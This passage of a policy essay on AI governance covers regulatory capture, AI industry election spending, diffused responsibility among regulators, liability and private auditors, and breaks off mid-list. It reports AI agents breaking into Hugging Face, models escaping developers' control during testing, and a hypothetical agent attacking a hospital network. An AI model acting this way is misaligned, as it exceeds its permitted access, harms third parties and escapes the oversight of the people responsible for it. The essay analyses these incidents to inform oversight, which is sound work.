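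Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners partly offset this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in ratings of management, which probably leave the most room for judgment. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that federal examiners were making banks correct their problems.

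The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts had more bank failures, and more of their banks were unable to repay government aid from the 2008 crisis. Those are correlations between states, so they are weaker evidence than the ratings. But individual banks with a wide gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to fail later.

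The most useful finding for AI is that having federal and state examiners take turns made supervision significantly more lenient, although each bank kept the same two regulators. Both had previously overseen each bank in every period, until the system was changed to cut red tape. When both oversee a bank at once, the stricter one can always insist on a correction, but when they alternate, the lenient one's judgment stands until the next turn.

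The study is weaker evidence about capture itself. In a 2012 version, Agarwal and colleagues said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. The 2013 version found no support for corruption as an explanation, including leniency by examiners who hoped for jobs in banking. Local unemployment explained the most, which suggests that state examiners were lenient with banks to protect the local economy. State regulators also lacked money and trained staff. A regulator can therefore be too lenient without being corrupt, and the public may suffer just as much.

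The study also does not show that national regulators are always stricter. Three states have passed frontier AI laws while Congress has passed none, so federal regulation of AI may well be more lenient than state regulation.

### Countrywide's change of regulator

A company that can choose a lenient regulator does not need to capture a strict one. In November 2006, Countrywide Financial, then the biggest US mortgage lender, announced that it wanted to turn its national bank into a savings bank. The Los Angeles Times' *Countrywide seeks to become savings bank* (2006) reported that this would replace two regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), with one, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and that banks under the first two had stricter capital guidelines. The new regulator approved the conversion, which the OCC later recorded as taking effect on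 March 12, 2007.

Countrywide said that it would be better positioned for growth with a single primary regulator, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion*. The economist Dean Baker says in *Post Uncovers Countrywide's Regulator Shopping* that the company wanted less scrutiny of its lending, and it may have had both motives.

The regulators had their own financial reason to accommodate banks. *Neglect and Inaction*, a report by the advocacy group Center for Responsible Lending, points out that the Office of Thrift Supervision and the OCC relied on fees from the banks they chartered. It argues that they avoided actions that might drive a bank to another regulator. If so, competition between regulators weakened them even when no bank was applying pressure.

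Countrywide had made many risky loans before it switched, so the new regulator can't be the main cause of its collapse. Banks can also have legitimate reasons to switch. *Shopping for Bank Regulators* (Mullin, 2019) describes how Fifth Third Bank moved from a state to a national charter because it operated in many states and wanted a single examiner. Congress nevertheless abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2010 and made it harder for banks to switch.

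An AI developer that sells throughout the United States can't choose which attorney general may sue it. It has more choice over where to test an unreleased model, so AI most resembles Countrywide's situation in pre-release testing. A regulator that depended on fees from developers who could leave would have the same reason to be lenient.

### Money in AI politics

AI companies and their investors can also try to influence who writes the laws. In the 2026 elections they did this mainly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

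The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also a large donor.

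A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's affiliated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in June the safety-minded groups were ahead in spending, at nearly $28 million to $22 million. By the election, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

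Donors who favor AI safety can capture a legislature too. Anthropic builds frontier models, so it could gain from safety rules that it already follows and its competitors don't. But companies that want no rules can accuse their opponents of seeking capture, a tactic that a post on the forum LessWrong calls *Reverse Regulatory Capture*. When both sides have rich donors, each side has a reason to expose the other, but all the donors still have a stake in AI companies or strong views about AI.

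The spending produced few clear victories. In a Democratic primary in New York City, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's frontier AI law. Safety groups spent $15 million to $19 million supporting him, depending on which groups are counted. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who promised to pursue the same AI agenda and told both companies that he would not take his cues from them. In November, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million, their largest sum in a competitive race, on a Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) finds that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent on competitive races went to losing candidates.

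Election results are a poor measure of influence, though, because they would miss a legislator who quietly drops an AI bill to avoid an $8 million campaign against it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians.

The industry has also spent heavily in the states. Google, Meta and other technology interests provided at least 20 percent of the contributions to outside groups in California's 2026 legislative races (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*). California matters more than most states because New York and Illinois based their frontier AI laws on the state's law. If a company gets a weak law passed in California, other states may copy it, and the company may not have to win over their legislators.

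### Influence before a bill becomes law

New York's law shows how hard it is to identify capture. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. CNBC reports that Leading the Future then supported the law but kept opposing Bores, who had backed the stronger version.

The result would be the same if the industry had captured the governor, if companies had made a persuasive case, or if Hochul sincerely wanted the two states' rules to match. Showing capture would require evidence that Hochul thought the stronger version was better for the public and gave it up to please the industry.

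Companies can also influence policy long before there is a bill. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These are experts' opinions, so they don't show how often such methods work.

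If the experts are right, the calculation that assumes regulators are independent is too optimistic. Regulators in California, Washington and Brussels read much of the same research and hear many of the same arguments. A company that convinced researchers that a danger was imaginary would not have to win over each regulator separately. Public funding for research that developers don't control would help protect all the regulators from this kind of influence.

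### Expertise and access

Several small regulators may each have less expertise than one large regulator, and so depend more on what companies tell them. The bank study supports this objection, since the states were lenient partly because they lacked staff and money. But small regulators could each be much easier to win over and still be safer as a group. If any one of three could block a release, a firm with an independent 67 percent chance of winning over each would have about a 30 percent chance of winning over all three (0.67³ ≈ 0.3).

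This assumes that an honest regulator will notice the danger, but a regulator without engineers may not. Three small regulators could share a technical team and still make their own decisions. That would be cheaper than hiring three teams, but companies could then mislead all three regulators by misleading one team.

Another objection is that only large firms can afford to take part in every forum. Tran and colleagues review research which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. Their own results are more encouraging: universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses. However, their study left out comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and covered only federal agencies. A charity that can answer one federal consultation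 may not be able to follow bills in dozens of states.

The decision rule also affects this objection. If any one regulator can block a release, a charity with little money has to persuade only one of them, while the company has to win over all of them. If a single authority can overrule the rest, both sides must compete for its support, and the company can concentrate its money there. This may be one reason Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook, although one set of rules is also cheaper to follow.

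## Divided responsibility, gaps and buck-passing

Critics of polycentric governance often say that when everyone is responsible for safety, nobody takes responsibility for it. If each regulator leaves oversight to another, a company can avoid scrutiny without having to influence any of them. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how the responsible bodies divide the work.

Suppose three lifeguards work on the same beach. If each watches one stretch, their responsibility is divided, and a swimmer near a boundary may be in a gap that none of them watches. If all three are responsible for the whole beach, their responsibility is shared. If all three see a swimmer in trouble and each assumes another will go in, their responsibility is diffused. Shared responsibility can easily become diffused, because the colleagues who make the beach safer also give each guard a reason not to act.

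A duty to prevent harm is different from blame after harm occurs. Lifeguards have to watch the water even on days when nobody gets into trouble, but they can be blamed only when something has gone wrong. Blame, like penalties, comes too late once a catastrophe has happened, so the duty matters more for catastrophic risks.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Two common answers are to blame whoever is in charge and to blame the whole organization. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility and preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the result and could have acted otherwise.

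People in organizations often say that if they hadn't done something, someone else would have. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excuse worked for one person it would work for everyone, and nobody would be responsible. The excuse would be no better coming from a developer that released a dangerous model because a rival was about to release a similar one.

Thompson concedes that the harm in a large disaster can exceed anything the individuals involved could reasonably answer for, even when their mistakes are added together. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that it is hasty to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. Even if they are right, an investigation comes after the harm. Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must look for flaws in how an organization works and get them fixed.

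### Why each may wait for another

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled diffused responsibility as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose several bodies know that an AI model is dangerous, and any one of them could stop it. A body that acts loses 1 unit, in money or political trouble, and saves each of them, including itself, from a loss of 10.

A single body would always act. With several, each would prefer that another paid the cost. If they can't coordinate and all follow the same strategy, each ends up acting at random, just often enough that acting and waiting cost the same on average. Let q be the chance that any one of them does not act, and n the number of bodies. Waiting leads to the loss of 10 only if none of the other n − 1 acts, so

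10 × q^(n−1) = 1

With two bodies, each acts 90 percent of the time (q = 0.1), and nobody acts in 0.1² = 1 percent of cases. With ten, each acts about 23 percent of the time (q ≈ 0.774), and nobody acts in nearly 8 percent of cases.

| Bodies that could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 68% | 3% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |

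However many bodies join, the chance that nobody acts stays below 10 percent. But the group wastes effort, because when ten bodies choose separately, more than two act on average. If they could agree on one volunteer, that body's effort alone would always stop the danger.

*Let George Do It* explains that the game assumes everyone chooses at the same time, one volunteer is enough, and only volunteers bear the burden of acting. The calculation also assumes that all the bodies see the danger and would bear the same burden if they acted. Real regulators can talk to one another, which should help. But they may be unsure whether there is a danger, which probably makes waiting more tempting.

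Experiments support only part of the theory. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer as groups grew, whereas the theory predicts that they become more common.

One explanation is that some people will never make the sacrifice needed to help, and a lone bystander may be one of them. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) tested this by giving participants €10 each and letting them pay €3 to guarantee €5 to someone who had nothing. The recipient did better with one possible helper than with two or three when most participants had paid when alone, but did better with a group when most had not.

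Campos-Mercade also reanalyzed 80 earlier studies of bystanders. In 48 of them, a person in need was more likely to get help from a group than from a lone bystander, and the reverse was true in the other 32. Groups and lone bystanders were about equally likely to provide help when roughly 80 percent of people would have helped alone.

The same reasoning applies to the ten bodies. Suppose some would never act, but at least a quarter would act if alone. The group would still fail in nearly 8 percent of cases, so a single regulator would be safer only if it were more than about 92 percent likely to act. A well-run agency with a clear legal duty might be that reliable, but one under political pressure might not. These experiments involved individuals, often strangers, so they are only a rough guide to how agencies behave.

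### One harm and five excuses

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's computers breaks into a hospital's network and shuts down its patient records system. Five organizations might have prevented this, and each could blame another.

| Organization | What it could have done | Its excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, which trained the model | Trained and tested the model better | The deployer gave the agent too much access |
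| Cloud host, which ran the model | Noticed the attack and cut the agent off | The developer is responsible for what its model does |
| Deployer, which sold the agent to the company | Limited what the agent could reach | The evaluator found no serious problem |
| Evaluator, which tested the model before release | Tested it for unauthorized break-ins | The developer allowed too little time, and only the regulator could block the release |
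| Regulator | Demanded stronger safeguards | Neither the developer nor the evaluator reported a danger |

All five excuses could be true. Thompson's criteria help to separate them by focusing on what each organization should have known and could have changed. An evaluator that saw the model attempt a break-in and left it out of its report would be much more to blame than a cloud host that had no lawful way to see what the agent was doing.

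The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved fewer organizations, since OpenAI had built the models and was testing them itself, but it exposed a possible gap in European law. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) notes that legal experts disagree. The AI Office has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic anyway, and Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could begin as early as December. If the Act does not apply, the regulator with some of the strongest powers over AI models will have little authority over this kind of accident.

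### Looking for gaps in the rules

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scores 21 AI governance instruments, including laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and international declarations, on 29 kinds of risk in eight domains to find gaps. An instrument got 0 for a risk it did not mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with some means of enforcement.

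The average score was 0.64. When Franklin grouped the scores by domain, 58 percent were 0, 30 percent were 1, 10 percent were 2, and 2 percent were 3. The domain averages ranged from 0.30 for economic and systemic risks to 1.04 for alignment and control. Eleven kinds of risk scored close to zero across all the instruments. They included coordination in a crisis and monitoring for models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

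A low average doesn't prove there is a gap. If one strict law scored 3 on a risk and the other 20 instruments ignored it, the average would be only 0.14, but a regulator would have the power to act. If all 21 merely mentioned the risk, the average would be 1, but nobody would have to do anything. The highest score for each risk is a better guide to gaps, provided the instrument with that score applies to the developer in question.

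Companies' own policies scored highest on dangerous frontier models. Anthropic's safety policy averaged 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. But Franklin also writes that no company policy scored 3 on any kind of risk, which is impossible if one averaged 2.3, so some of the published figures must be wrong. The broader point, that companies' voluntary promises are often more detailed than the law, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

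The scores are also one person's judgments of written documents, although Franklin published the reasoning behind them. They date from April 2026, before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, and a well-written rule can score 3 even if nobody enforces it. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from a Georgetown University research center, describes a much larger project that used an AI model to classify more than 950 documents. Its researchers first compared five models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. Larger samples help, but finding out who will act in an emergency also requires asking the organizations or running a drill.

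### Naming who must act

The 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico shows why having many overseers may not be enough. An explosion on a drilling rig killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. Several agencies oversaw the drilling, but none had overall authority, and Thompson thinks this probably contributed to the disaster. Divided authority was not the only cause, since the main regulator was also responsible for promoting drilling and some of its senior officials were too close to the industry.

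The government responded by splitting that regulator into three parts to separate the conflicting tasks. Thompson acknowledges the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more, but argues that the new hands would have precise duties and no competing mission. When two overseers have equal authority, rules can give one priority if they disagree. The US Commerce Department has a similar conflict over AI, because it promotes American business and can also force a model off the market.

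An official made responsible for oversight needs enough power to do the job. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, the official inquiry recommended a single national director of intelligence. Congress created the post, but Thompson notes that the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. Similarly, if one official had the duty to prevent AI disasters but no access to models or power to stop them, the appointment would mainly determine who gets blamed.

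Another remedy is a backstop, an authority that must act when the others have not. It can do harm if the others rely on it, much as duplicate checkers may slacken. In the example of the ten bodies, if a backstop deals with 90 percent of the dangers left to it and nobody else acts, each body has a 10 percent chance of losing 10. That is an average loss of 1, which is no more than the cost of acting. No body gains by acting first, so the danger gets through 10 percent of the time, instead of about 8 percent without the backstop. The backstop in this example helps only if it succeeds more than about 92 percent of the time.

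Penalties can solve this problem. If one body has the first duty to act, and the fine for failing is certain and larger than the cost of acting, that body has good reason not to wait for others. A law could, for example, give a developer one hour to shut down an escaped model, require the cloud host to cut the model off if the developer doesn't, and let the regulator fine whichever failed. The host would then mostly have to step in because of mistakes or broken equipment.

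### Making one wrongdoer pay for all

A victim may also face several organizations that blame one another. Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, who can then try to make the others pay their shares. Suppose a hospital patient suffers a loss of $10 million, and a court finds the deployer 70 percent at fault and the developer 30 percent. If the deployer is bankrupt, the patient can still collect the full $10 million from the developer. If each had to pay only its own share, the patient would get $3 million.

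Joint and several liability gives a rich developer a reason to check what its customers do with its models. But a company that was only slightly at fault could have to pay for nearly all the damage. A small nonprofit evaluator facing that risk might stop testing the most dangerous models. Legislators could therefore limit what evaluators owe for honest mistakes while leaving companies that profit from a model fully liable.

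American states differ on how to divide liability among several wrongdoers. In California, each wrongdoer can owe all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Florida generally makes each pay only its own share of both.

Since January 2026, a defendant in California that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The law prevents only one kind of buck-passing, because defendants can still argue that another company was at fault. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology relied on this law in September when it sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

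In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so people who sue over a company's carelessness must rely on national laws.

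A separate EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, that goes on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims will have to prove that a defect caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be made to pay for all of it. The directive protects only individuals, so an injured patient could use it after the break-in but the hospital could not.

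### Asking a judge to stop the work

Because compensation comes only after harm, some plaintiffs want courts to prevent the harm. Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models are aligned with human values. California also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the company complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

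That complaint is self-interested, but an order against one developer would leave its rivals free to do the same. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division together in San Francisco, asking the court to bar further development of the most advanced models.

The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices they call unlawful:

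- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the public's health or enjoyment. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of November 13.

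If the plaintiffs won, one state judge would in effect become a lead actor for most of the American industry, without a technical staff or authority over developers in China. But the case could also force several companies to defend their safety measures in the same court, where each would find it harder to blame the others. They also face the opposite accusation in another lawsuit, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. Fear of such suits could discourage developers from agreeing on who should act first.

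### Harm too large to repay

The main objection to relying on liability is that nobody could pay for a catastrophe, and in the worst case there might be no victims left to sue. A company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $500 billion of harm or $50 trillion. Insurance would not close the gap. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's own share-sale filing, in which the company warns that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

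Gabriel Weil, a law professor, replies that courts can make a company pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens, when it causes a smaller harm that could have been catastrophic. They would add punitive damages, which punish and deter instead of compensating the victim, to reflect the larger risk. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $100 million. If it also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, a court would have to award $10 billion for each near miss to make the developer bear the full expected cost.

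*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a LawAI report, also recommends expanding punitive damages to cover catastrophic risks that nobody can insure. It combines this with compulsory insurance for certain uses and, for some AI harms, strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness.

Weil's proposal would require large changes in American law. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, the award in the example would be 1,000 times that. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about it. A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by setting penalties for specific events, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

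A large penalty for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them. Courts or legislators could reduce the penalty for companies that report an accident promptly and increase it for those that conceal one. Even then, liability would not protect against a danger that produces no near misses before a catastrophe.

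## Governing through auditors, standards bodies and insurers

If a danger gives no warning before a catastrophe, someone has to look for it in advance. Few regulators have enough staff to examine every frontier model themselves, so they often work through intermediaries such as auditors, standards organizations and insurers. These intermediaries can provide expertise the regulator lacks, but they may also come to serve the interests of the companies they check.

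### Command, delegation and orchestration

The simplest way to regulate is by command, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. A regulator can instead delegate some of its work to an agent, which it instructs and can dismiss for doing the work badly.

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes a third way, called orchestration. The regulator finds a body that already wants roughly the same thing and supports it with money, information or public endorsement. The body takes part voluntarily, so the regulator can't give it orders. For example, the UN Environment Programme has no power over companies, but it supported the Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards many companies use to report their effects on the environment. *Orchestration* (2015) finds this approach widespread among international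 organizations.

Command suits a regulator that knows what it wants and can see whether companies comply. Delegation suits one that lacks staff but can judge the work of the body it delegates to. Orchestration suits one that lacks authority or expertise but can find a willing partner. It is a poor choice if the partner's aims differ from the regulator's, because the regulator can do little more than withdraw its support.

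*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) describes all such arrangements with one model, which has a regulator, an intermediary and a target (RIT). The intermediary may supply expertise, help the target comply, monitor it, or persuade outsiders to trust it. *Enriching the RIT framework*, also by Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, stresses that intermediaries have their own goals, and that it matters who selects them and how.

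### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but leaves most of the method open. The European Commission had independent experts fill in the details in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter on safety and security, and other chapters cover transparency and copyright.

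The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the code can follow it to show they comply with the Act, with less paperwork than other methods require. For these companies, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the code's benefit for that subject, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

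The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," ITPro reported. Meta must still obey the Act, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) pointed out. It can stay in the European market without signing, but it has given up a convenient way to comply.

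Signing the safety chapter also commits a company to say who inside it answers for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: oversight, which might fall to a board committee; ownership of risks, to the managers who build a model; support and monitoring, to a risk officer; and assurance, to an internal auditor who checks that all of this happens. The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This makes it harder for managers to blame one another, though it doesn't settle who must act when several organizations could.

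The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a duty to use independent evaluators, but a company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. While the code was still in draft, the think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a failed four-week search. It also wanted the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme, which would give the office some say over who does the checking, a choice otherwise left largely to the developer.

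To enforce the EU AI Act, the AI Office can demand information, impose fines and order companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received the office's first requests for information. Bot Mutiny, relaying Euronews, reports that the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The office later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

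In September, after the break-ins, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of a model recall, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The threat gives force to what would otherwise be pure orchestration, but officials have to know when to use it. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

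### Standards that arrived late

The EU also planned to rely on technical standards, and asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. If the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. The Commission expected the first of these standards in 2026.

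Work on standards for the EU AI Act was already behind schedule in April 2025 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, 2025). That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with publication due by the end of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, critics said that a smaller group would weaken the principle of consensus.

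Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, wrote that experts had argued heatedly over working methods and who could take part, and that delays had put the EU AI Act's timetable in doubt. The European Commission has since announced that the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

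The fast-tracked drafts concern those high-risk systems, so the delay did not suspend the duties of frontier developers, who have the code of practice instead. But the delay shows a drawback of relying on intermediaries. Even with the power to set companies a deadline, the EU could not make several hundred volunteers agree in time on what compliance meant.

### Private verifiers with public licenses

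*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a more ambitious plan that would hand much of the checking to private companies. The government would decide what level of safety it wanted and license private regulators able to achieve it. AI developers would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would inspect their results and withdraw the licenses of those that did badly.

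SB 813, a 2025 California bill, used part of this idea. As first drafted, it would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over harm their models caused. The bill stalled in committee. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* similarly proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

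States have been only slightly more willing to require ordinary audits. California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. Illinois did adopt yearly audits, but its auditors, unlike a licensed verifier, apply standards that the developer wrote.

Competition between verifiers works well only if the government can tell good ones from bad ones. It could compare accident rates for common failures, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose one verifier leaves a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe per year and another leaves a 1 percent chance. After ten years, the worse verifier would still have about a 90 percent chance of having had no catastrophe (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and it might have won more customers in the meantime by being cheaper and quicker.

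Developers could also shop around, as Countrywide did, and a single verifier's mistake would then be enough for a dangerous model to pass. The law could prevent this by making the first verdict binding, or at least by requiring verifiers to publish refusals.

Offering developers legal protection would attract them to a voluntary verification scheme, but it would also reduce what they stand to lose when the verifier is wrong. A safer version would protect only developers that had told the verifier everything relevant, and would leave the verifier open to lawsuits for careless work.

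### Ratings that the sellers paid for

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were intermediaries of this kind. They rated bonds by the risk that the borrower would not repay, and US regulators wrote the ratings into their rules. For example, banks could hold less capital against highly rated bonds. But the sellers of the bonds chose and paid the agencies, and a seller that expected a bad rating could go to another agency.

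The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that in 2006 the credit rating agency Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given that rating that year.

Some evidence suggests that payment by sellers mattered, though it was not the only cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Another study cited in the paper found that, inside a single agency, the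 team that monitored existing securities was more accurate than the business-minded team that rated new ones.

### Boeing's own inspectors

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe but had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf. Boeing chose and paid these employees, and they worked under its managers.

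A US House committee's investigation, published in 2020, cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did this work, in which 39 percent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure. Several employees doing this work also knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, a delay the company considered potentially catastrophic, but they did not tell the FAA.

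The FAA had a practical reason to delegate. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. US airlines had also gone nine years without a fatal crash before 2018 while the FAA was delegating. But airlines make millions of flights a year, and independent investigators study every serious accident, so aviation can usually correct a bad certification before it does much harm. Frontier AI has less of this feedback, so its safety depends more on getting the first check right.

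A regulator that delegates can also lose the knowledge it needs to supervise. Boeing made the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know this when they decided what pilots needed to be told. More independent inspectors might have reported the change, but the FAA would still have needed engineers who understood why it mattered. Congress later required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and banned companies from interfering with those employees' work.

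### The Gujarat experiment

The cases of rating agencies and Boeing suggest that checkers become lenient when they depend on the companies they check. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this directly. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules already included safeguards often recommended for AI auditors. Audit firms needed qualified staff, could lose their certification for inaccurate reports, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

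These safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors were probably not taking them all. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for one air pollutant, but independent measurements found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

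Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something different for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, about half of them chosen at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
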